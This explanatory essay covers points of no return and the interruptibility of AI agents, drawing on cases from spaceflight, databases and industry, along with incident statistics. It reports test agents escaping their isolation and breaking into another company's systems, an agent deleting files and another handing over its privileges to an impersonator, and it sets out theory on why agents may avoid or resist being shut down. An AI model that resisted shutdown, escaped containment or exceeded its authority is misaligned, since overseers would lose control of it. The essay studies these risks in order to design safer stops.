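The Space Shuttle's computers could shut down its three main engines, but nobody could shut down its two solid-fuel boosters once they were burning. According to *SRB Ignition*, a NASA reference page, the computers started the engines 6.6 seconds before liftoff, shut them down if any failed to reach 90 percent thrust within three seconds, and lit the boosters only when the countdown reached zero. NASA could thus test the engines under real conditions while it could still keep the Shuttle on the ground. An engine manager told Smithsonian Magazine that, before zero, "We are not willing to lift off if we lose redundancy."

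The computers stopped five launches in those last seconds, according to NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort*. In June 1984 they halted Discovery's countdown four seconds before liftoff because one engine had not ignited. In August 1994 they halted Endeavour's with 1.9 seconds left because a sensor showed a dangerously high temperature in an engine pump. A crew would have struggled to notice such a fault, agree on what it meant and act in time. But reacting this quickly also meant stopping for false alarms, and in two of the five cases the cause turned out to be a faulty sensor.

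The danger continued after the 1984 halt. The displays showed that the computers had not shut down one engine, and people briefly feared that it was still burning, but it had never started. Meanwhile, an invisible hydrogen fire had broken out at the rear of the Shuttle, and the astronauts would have run through it if they had left immediately.

An intervention can fail even when it is fast enough. Once the space shuttle's boosters were burning, the crew had no way to escape them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined the options after Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The normal sequence for separating the crew's vehicle took 18 seconds, far too long in an emergency. A faster sequence took about three seconds, but analysis showed that if the boosters were still thrusting, the vehicle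 would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently, probably killing the crew.

NASA considered a system for cutting off the boosters' thrust. The sudden loss of thrust could have broken the Shuttle, and early reviews suggested that strengthening the structure would add 19,600 pounds. NASA dropped the idea in April 1973, partly because it expected good design to prevent booster failures. That decision, almost thirteen years before the Challenger accident, made ignition the point of no return for a booster failure. A cutoff might not have saved Challenger anyway, since the Shuttle had no means of detecting that a booster was about to fail. Teitel, writing for the History channel's website, describes a puff of black smoke from the right booster on the launch pad and then a flame about a minute into the flight. The crew was already past the point of no return when the flame appeared.

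A main engine failure left the crew more options, each with its own time limits. During roughly the first four minutes, the Shuttle could fly back to the launch site. Later it could land in Africa or Europe, and later still it could circle the Earth once or settle into a lower orbit than planned. So the crew could still survive after it was too late to turn back. In July 1985, Challenger settled into a lower orbit after an engine shut down during ascent, and the mission met most of its science objectives.

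### Two-phase commit

In software, the point of no return can be a single entry in a log. Suppose a payment moves money between two banks, each with its own database. Either both databases must record the payment or neither must. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the usual method, two-phase commit, in which a separate program acts as coordinator:

1. One database finishes its preparations and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
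2. The coordinator asks the other database to prepare, and that database replies when it has done so.
3. The coordinator records the decision to commit in storage that survives a crash.
4. It sends a commit message to both databases, which then make the change permanent.

When a coordinator manages a payment between two banks, either bank's database can cancel the payment on its own until it reports that it is prepared. After that, it must wait for the coordinator, which can still cancel until it decides to commit. While the commit message is in transit, nobody can cancel the payment, even though neither bank has made the change permanent. An operator who checked only the two balances would wrongly conclude that the payment could still be cancelled.

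If the coordinator crashes after both databases have prepared, neither database can determine whether the coordinator had decided to commit. They have to wait, because a wrong guess could leave one bank recording a payment that the other had cancelled. Gray and Lamport's alternative, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and can continue as long as F + 1 are working. The decision is just as final, but with three coordinators, for instance, the databases can still receive it after one coordinator crashes.

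### Chemical plants, cars and machine guards

Chemical engineers call the available time the process safety time, but definitions differ on when it ends. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from the IEC 61508 standard in which the period ends earlier, when the protective action has to be complete.

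When a process keeps changing after the equipment has acted, the action must be completed some time before the hazardous event. For example, suppose a reactor would burst ten minutes after losing its cooling, and its pressure keeps rising for two minutes after emergency cooling reaches full flow. The emergency cooling must then reach full flow within eight minutes. If it does so at minute nine, the reactor still bursts.

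Part of the process safety time passes before the safety system reacts. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade publication, separates the time until a measurement reaches the trip point, the threshold that triggers the safety system, from the time left for the system to work. A note from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, discusses a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The note counts from the trip point because it may be impossible to determine when the original fault occurred. If the imaginary reactor trips at minute four, it has six minutes left before it bursts, so the rule allows a response of just under three minutes. The cooling then reaches full flow around minute seven, three minutes before the burst but only one minute before the real deadline, because of the reactor's own two-minute delay. The note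 also raises the question of what justifies the figure of one half, which seems to be a judgment about how cautious to be.

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the time between a fault and the hazardous event that could follow if no safety mechanism acted. The car must detect the fault and react within this interval. If a steering motor starts to pull a fast-moving car out of its lane, the interval may be a fraction of a second, too short for a design that relies on the driver to notice a warning light and respond.

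Factories can gain time by adding distance. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, which stops when a hand or body breaks a beam. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, requires enough separation for the danger to end before the person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

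S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation in millimetres, K is the speed of the approaching person and T is the total time the system takes to respond. D_DS is how far a hand can pass the beams before they detect it, and Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The previous edition used S = (K × T) + C. D_DS replaces C, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation.

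Suppose the controls respond in 0.05 seconds, the machine then takes 0.18 seconds to stop, and engineers add a tolerance of 0.02 seconds, so T is 0.25 seconds. For illustration, D_DS is 100 mm and Z is 20 mm. For a reaching hand, K starts at 2,000 mm per second, which gives a separation of 620 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard permits using the walking speed of 1,600 mm per second instead, which reduces the separation to 520 mm. If worn brakes later add 0.1 seconds, the person can travel another 160 mm before the machine stops, far more than the 20 mm supplement covers.

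The formula has no term for decision time because breaking a beam always triggers a stop. It also makes assumptions about how people move, and the standard does not cover someone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine.

### Applying the condition to agents

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A halt that took the full 35 seconds would have come 26 seconds too late, even if someone had ordered it the instant the deletion began. The 35 seconds also do not include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. The same halt could be fast enough to stop an agent that spends an hour copying confidential files.

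Operators can often meet the condition more easily by delaying an action than by speeding up the halt. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes of the deletion. With Railway's current 48-hour delay, he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel it.

People and programs also fail to use the time they have to intervene. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In most of them, the record contained enough evidence to stop the failure, but nobody used it. The fault was detected in about a third of the runs, but the response never removed the faulty state. The researchers annotated the runs with help from AI tools and have not yet checked the annotations against human ones, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a faster halt would have helped little in runs where nobody acted on the evidence.

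An agent can still fail after an accurate warning and a timely intervention. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) shows this by testing language models as critics that correct an agent partway through a task. The corrections made agents worse, sometimes drastically, when the agents usually succeeded without help. They helped agents that usually failed, but only by about one to three percentage points even under favourable conditions. The critics depended on the agent to use their advice, so these results are little evidence about how well an external stop would work.

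### When the point is hard to locate

A pilot can read V1 from an instrument, but sometimes people can identify the point of no return only afterwards. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, looked for it in 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs. They rebuilt the agent's working environment as it had been at various steps, then let the agent continue from each step many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

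V(hₜ) = the probability of success, given the history hₜ after t steps and the steps still allowed

In this study, the point of no return is the first step at which V was, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than 0.15 both there and at every later step measured. For example, if 24 continuations from a step all fail, the upper limit on V is about 0.10. Success after the point of no return is therefore unlikely, but not necessarily impossible.

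Mapping one failed run took 331 continuations on average, far too many for an operator to repeat at every step of a live task. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit. Typically the agent had just read something and settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. It had not yet changed any code, so there was nothing to undo, and a reviewer who checked only edits would have had nothing to inspect. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

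Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 steps the models marked, seven matched the largest drop and 43 came after the point of no return. A late mark was not necessarily wrong, because the models were asked to find the first mistake and not the point of no return, but an operator who waited for the marked step would often have intervened too late.

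Restarting the agent could still work even after it had almost no chance of succeeding by continuing. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting failing runs at the point of no return would raise the overall success rate on these tasks from 44 to 53 percent, assuming the operator never restarted a run that would have succeeded. Their point of no return applied to letting the agent continue, and an operator who could restart it had longer to intervene.

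When harm accumulates, as it did when a coding agent deleted 48,000 files, a late stop can still limit it. Each file had its own point of no return, so the operator lost the chance to save all of them almost at once but could still save those not yet deleted. Similarly, the crew of the aircraft that ended up in the swamp braked too late to stay on the runway, but braking slowed it from 158 knots to 35 by the runway's end. Stopping is therefore still worthwhile when the best outcome is out of reach, unless it would do more harm than continuing.

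A series of steps can also be irreversible even when each step looks reversible on its own. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's storage. Deleting the only backup looks reversible because someone can make another from the live database, and deleting the live database looks reversible because someone can restore it from the backup. If the agent deletes both, the data is gone, so it is a mistake to judge both deletions from the starting state. Once the backup is gone, deleting the database is irreversible, which makes the second deletion the point of no return.

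Limits on time and storage can have the same effect. If a document system keeps only the last thirty versions, an agent that saves thirty small edits may push out the original without making a change that looks dangerous. If each of a hundred changes takes an hour to undo, one person needs a hundred hours to undo them all, which is too long if customers need the service back tomorrow. A reviewer who looks at each step separately will approve each one. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to ask before each step whether someone could still undo that step and all the earlier ones in the time available.

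## Interruptibility: stopping a system from outside

Someone has to be able to stop a series of steps before it becomes irreversible. Interruptibility strictly means the ability to halt a system. Engineers who build agents often also use the word for pausing, redirecting and reversing, although these have different requirements.

Suppose an agent is emailing a new price to 500 customers, and after 200 emails a manager notices that the price is wrong. She can pause the agent, so that it keeps its place in the list and can resume later. She can redirect it by giving it the right price for the remaining 300 emails. She can halt it, which ends the job. Or she can try to reverse what it has done, which here means sending 200 corrections.

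Pausing works only if the software saves enough of the agent's state to resume from. Redirecting works only if the agent acts on the new instruction. Reversing an action depends on whoever controls the affected system, as PocketOS depended on Railway. Halting needs neither a saved state nor the agent's cooperation if the stop is external and the agent cannot alter it.

Operators also have options short of terminating an agent and canceling its credentials. They can slow its tool calls, block its access to one sensitive database, or cut it off from the network. A milder response does less damage if the alarm is false, so operators should be more willing to use it early.

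### Redirecting an agent partway through a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope when a user changes the instructions midway. They used 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including an online shop, a forum and a map service. For each task, a language model wrote a first request that was incomplete, mistaken or cluttered with extra conditions, and a later message correcting it. The researchers first let the agent work on the flawed request without interruption and counted its steps. They then replayed the run and delivered the correction 60 percent of the way through.

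When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks within 30 further actions. The rate was 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 26 percent for a Qwen3 model and 23 percent for Mistral Large 3. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. Without the message, Opus completed 13 percent of these tasks. For tasks where the message corrected a mistake in the first request, Opus completed 54 percent with the message and 2 percent without it.

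The interruptions hardly changed the number of actions the agents took. In the runs with an added requirement, the average difference for every model was less than one action. The models wrote more, however, from about 38 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) for Qwen3 to about 1,700 for Haiku. The largest increases were mostly in tasks that the agent failed both with and without the interruption.

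In another set of runs, the missing information arrived in up to three messages. Opus completed 5 percent of the tasks with no message, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with three. DeepSeek completed one fewer task out of 165 with three messages than with two. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but a difference of one task is very weak evidence of this.

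An agent can fail to act on a correction. In one example, an agent was using a map site to compare walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the route before answering. An operator who redirects an agent therefore has to check what it does next, because the agent may acknowledge a correction and still act on the old instruction.

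The uninterrupted runs never received the missing information, so they don't show how well the agents would have done with complete instructions from the start. Some of the failures presumably happened because the tasks were hard. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most importantly, the interruptions gave the agents new instructions rather than ordering them to stop. The results therefore apply to redirecting an agent, which needs its cooperation, and provide little evidence about halting one from outside.

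### What machine standards require of a stop

Emergency stops on factory machinery have long been standardized. ISO 13850, the international standard, requires a function "initiated by a single human action" that overrides all others, as Perez notes. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a roller shouldn't have to find a menu or confirm a choice. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command.

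IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An immediate power cut may suit a small conveyor belt, but a robot arm swinging a heavy part may need power to brake, so a controlled stop is safer. Leaving the power on helps when a machine must hold a part in position while someone measures it. Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

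The stop categories have rough equivalents for software agents. Killing the agent's program immediately resembles category 0 and may leave a file half written. Letting it finish or roll back the current database transaction and then cancelling its credentials resembles category 1. Pausing it with its credentials still valid resembles category 2. Pausing is convenient when an operator wants to correct the agent and continue, but in an emergency it leaves the agent able to act as soon as something resumes it.

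Stopping a system must also leave it in a safe state, which requires more than making it stand still. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and the air slowly leaked from the brakes. After standing still for hours, the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

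Engineers can avoid this kind of dependence by designing a system to enter a safe state when something fails. Perez writes that in chemical plants, a loss of power or signal usually drives the process towards shutdown. Railways once applied the same principle to communication. A guard protecting a stopped train laid small explosive charges on the rails behind it, and the driver of a following train had to stop on hearing one. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who then saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

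Some researchers want to build the same default into AI processors, which would keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their licence. A runaway system would then stop when its licence expired, without anyone having to get a stop order through to it. But someone would still have to decide whether to renew, because a licence that renewed automatically would provide no protection. A broken connection could also halt systems that were working properly.

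It is less clear what counts as a safe state for an agent. An agent that stops between charging a customer and recording the order leaves the customer having paid for something that nobody will send. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state" but does not define the phrase. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to work out in advance which jobs it could leave half-finished and who would deal with them.

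### Perez's four questions

People may not press a stop button even when it works. Perez treats stopping as an institutional practice and asks four questions about it: what can people stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts? The last two are easy to confuse. A pressure limit defines what evidence is enough, while a rule about whether a junior technician's warning can trigger a shutdown defines whose knowledge counts. Of the four cases he applies these questions to, he regards escalators as the easiest and AI agents as the hardest, with process plants and railways difficult in different ways.

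An escalator's stop button may go unused even though the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a subway station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

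A process plant is harder to stop safely because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a toxic release. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, and they need instruments to detect many of the dangers. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure, but staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In other cases, the person who recognizes a danger may lack the authority to stop the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one.

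Stopping a train affects the trains behind it. Passengers know what is happening in their carriage, but the driver and controllers know what is happening on the line. On modern trains, the passenger alarm therefore applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, noticed no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers this. People who order a stop need to know that someone has received the order and what will happen next.

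The developer of an AI agent, the company using it and the company running the servers can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The developer usually knows most about what the model can do, the company using it sees how it behaves in practice, and a customer may be the first to notice harm. Much of the evidence for stopping an agent also comes from companies that would lose money by stopping it. Unlike an escalator or a train, an agent may even tamper with that evidence or resist being stopped.

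A dispute in June 2026 raised all four of Perez's questions. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about who should decide, what evidence was enough and whose assessment of the danger should prevail. After training a filter to block the method, Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Anthropic withdrew a service rather than halting a particular action, but the same questions arise when someone wants to halt a single agent. The dispute also shows that a stop can reach much further than intended if nobody has built a narrower one.

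### Where to stop an agent

An agent's model and the program that carries out its requests often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could halt the agent:

| Where the halt acts | What it does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools | Cuts off a tool or service | The program, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
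| The program's server | Shuts the program down | A new copy started elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | Stop the model answering requests | The program and any tool calls already issued | The model's provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Processors already in use, since export controls cover acquiring them and not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
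| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs | The utility or data centre |

Suppose a travel company's agent schedules an email to every customer for six o'clock, asks a hotel to cancel forty rooms, and starts a second agent on a rented server. An hour before the email is due, the company finds that all three were mistakes and cuts off the first agent's access to its model. That agent can't do anything new, but the email is still in the mail service's queue, the hotel is processing the cancellations, and the second agent may still be running on a different account. The company has to cancel the email, call the hotel and shut down the rented server. To know about all three, it needs a record of everything the agent has started outside its own program, kept where the agent can't change it.

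Cancelling the agent's credentials is often better than stopping its program, because it also blocks any copies that use the same credentials. However, it doesn't necessarily cancel jobs that another service has already accepted. A mail service, for example, might check the credentials when the agent schedules an email but not when sending it. An operator who relies on cancelling credentials needs to test how each service handles accepted jobs.

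The people affected may be able to stop the harm without being able to stop the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 of its agents. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez notes that the agents had communicated through a shared store of software components, which OpenAI had meant them to read but not change. That store was another place where someone could have intervened, and it isn't among his six.

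OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

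These pauses stopped whole programmes of work for days. For a single job, OpenAI has the 35-second halt it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stopping the model's output prevents new instructions but does not by itself cancel those already sent to other software. OpenAI has also removed live internet access from its frontier training and has its strongest models continually test the containment. If the containment holds, an instruction issued just before the halt cannot reach an outside company's servers, although it could still do damage inside OpenAI's own systems.

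### Checking who gave the order

A stop command that anyone can issue is also open to abuse. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Perez concludes that a stop command requires verifying both who sent it and whether the sender has the authority to order that particular intervention. Both checks should take place outside the agent, because an agent that can be fooled by a display name cannot reliably verify identity.

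Attackers may also target the stopping mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. If it had worked as intended, the operators could have gone on believing that the shutdown system worked.

Requiring authentication can keep someone from stopping a system in an emergency. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. If the oven can be stopped only through the app, the child can't turn it off. He therefore proposes that equipment controlled by an agent should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use. An emergency stop triggered by a single human action, as in ISO 13850, serves the same purpose.

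These two recommendations are compatible if designers separate halting from other actions. Switching off an oven leaves it in a safe state, so letting anyone do it carries little risk. An agent should not delete files or transfer privileges just because someone has told it to stop. Where halting could itself cause serious harm, as in a chemical plant, it may have to be limited to people trained to do it. Where the public can stop something, some people will do so without good reason. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays.

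### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez found that roughly 80 percent of recorded AI incidents involved no stop. He started with 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident from the same summary and news reports. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

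Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm or the system's continued use. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the collision was already over, so Perez did not count the withdrawal as a stop.

The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

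| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a "kill switch", were the least common kind of stop. Institutions intervened more often. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Such decisions can end a system's use but are usually too slow to stop an individual action that takes seconds.

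Stops were more common with more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18 percent of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23 percent with systems that assist a human decision and 32 percent with agents. The two models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at judging what had stopped a system, so this pattern is tentative. Perez also can't tell whether the pattern arises because people are more wary of autonomous systems or because such systems are more dangerous.

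The models classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether one could have happened. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something necessary was missing. For 506 of these, the gap was legal or institutional, meaning that the means of stopping existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else do so. For the other 126, the gap was technical, meaning that someone would first have had to develop the means. The models classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, but this offers limited reassurance because a stop counted as possible even if the technology for it did not yet exist.

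The two models' classifications matched in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 percent on what had stopped the system, and in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but feasibility was clearly hard to judge. For instance, it is often unclear whether a stop was "available" to a company that could switch off its own system but had no duty to.

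Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules fixed in advance, and counted the remaining doubtful cases against his own argument. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80 to 86 percent. In the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the share was 83 percent. The finding that most recorded harms were not stopped therefore doesn't depend much on how he resolved disagreements. It could still be wrong if both models made the same mistakes. When Perez reviewed 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, he changed the classification of five.

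The split between legal and technical gaps is much less reliable. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and one of his rules affected it strongly. Under that rule, deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms counted as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 percent to 28 percent. That assumption is extreme, since platforms can often remove a deepfake once they know about it, but Perez acknowledges that they cannot reliably screen such content before publication. Which kind of gap is more common therefore depends heavily on whether stopping a deepfake means preventing its publication or taking it down afterwards.

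The missing piece also varied with the type of harm, and was legal or institutional in 92 percent of economic harm cases but in only 20 percent of physical harm cases. Among agents, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5. However, Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents, and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Six is too few to establish what usually prevents people from stopping an agent like the one at PocketOS.

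## Systems with reasons to avoid being stopped

An AI agent might interfere with its own stop button if being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. Suppose someone sends a robot for coffee, and the robot picks whichever plan is most likely to deliver it. If somebody switches the robot off on the way, no coffee arrives. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who cowrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Plans in which the off switch doesn't work are therefore more likely to succeed than plans in which it does.

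The robot in this example keeps itself on because being on is useful for fetching coffee, as it is for almost any other task, and not because it wishes to survive. When researchers write that such an agent "prefers" to stay on, they mean only that it reliably chooses actions that keep it on.

The incentive to avoid being stopped has no effect unless the system can take the off switch into account and interfere with its use. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. However well it plays, MuZero has no information about the people who could turn it off and no means of hindering them. An agent that can browse the web, run code and send messages may have both the information and the means.

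*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a system may also have several goals at once. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on could help it fetch the coffee but conflict with that goal. The coffee argument therefore shows that a system can have a reason to avoid being stopped, but not that this reason will outweigh its others.

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem hard, because an agent that did nothing would never interfere with the button.

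### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions even if it has no information about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Counting only these rewards, the outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. If it could disable the off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

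Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's training data can introduce a bias of its own. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. At step t, the agent takes action a with probability

θₜ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θₜ · I) · π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy it must follow during an interruption, such as standing still. I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θₜ is the probability that an interruption then takes effect.

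An agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, some sequence of θₜ rising towards 1 lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The warehouse robot would go on carrying boxes in the rain until someone stopped it, and do the same the next day.

The definition allows θₜ to be less than 1 because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation may never learn what to do there. Attempts to stop the agent therefore sometimes fail during learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θₜ = 1 − c′/log t is sufficient, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1 and the logarithm is natural, about one attempt in seven fails at step 1,000 and one in fourteen at step 1,000,000. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer, and an attempt that fails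 at one step can succeed at the next. But if an irreversible action takes only one step, the agent can complete it after a single failed attempt.

Two standard learning methods differ in whether they have this property. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest Q value available in the next state)
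- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (the Q value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose an agent goes outdoors, where its best action is worth 10 and a forced shutdown is worth 2. Ignoring the immediate reward and discounting, Q-learning uses a target of 10 whether or not a person interrupts. Sarsa uses 2 whenever a person interrupts, so its estimate of the value of going outside falls. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible if it continues to explore enough. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so. After an interruption, the modified version computes its target using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

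The proofs for these methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that no computer could run and that may make mistakes it can't recover from. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include the reinforcement learning methods developers commonly use to train language models, can have the property.

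Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. If people shut a robot down at two every morning, they want it to put down what it is carrying beforehand, but a robot that acts as if the shutdown will never come has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's sole aim is to benefit the person, and it has three options:

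1. It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's uncertainty.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The outcome is then worth whichever is larger, U or 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The robot's best option without the person is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

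Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot's best option on its own is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it defers, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, a gain of 6 over switching itself off.

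Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability q. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − q and the bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 20 × q = 6 − 14q

This falls to zero when q is 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is at least harmless. The danger comes when the robot is more confident that its action is good:

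| Robot's belief about the action | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain reaches zero | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | 6 − 14q | 43% | Switches itself off |
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 2 − 11q | 18% | Acts without asking |
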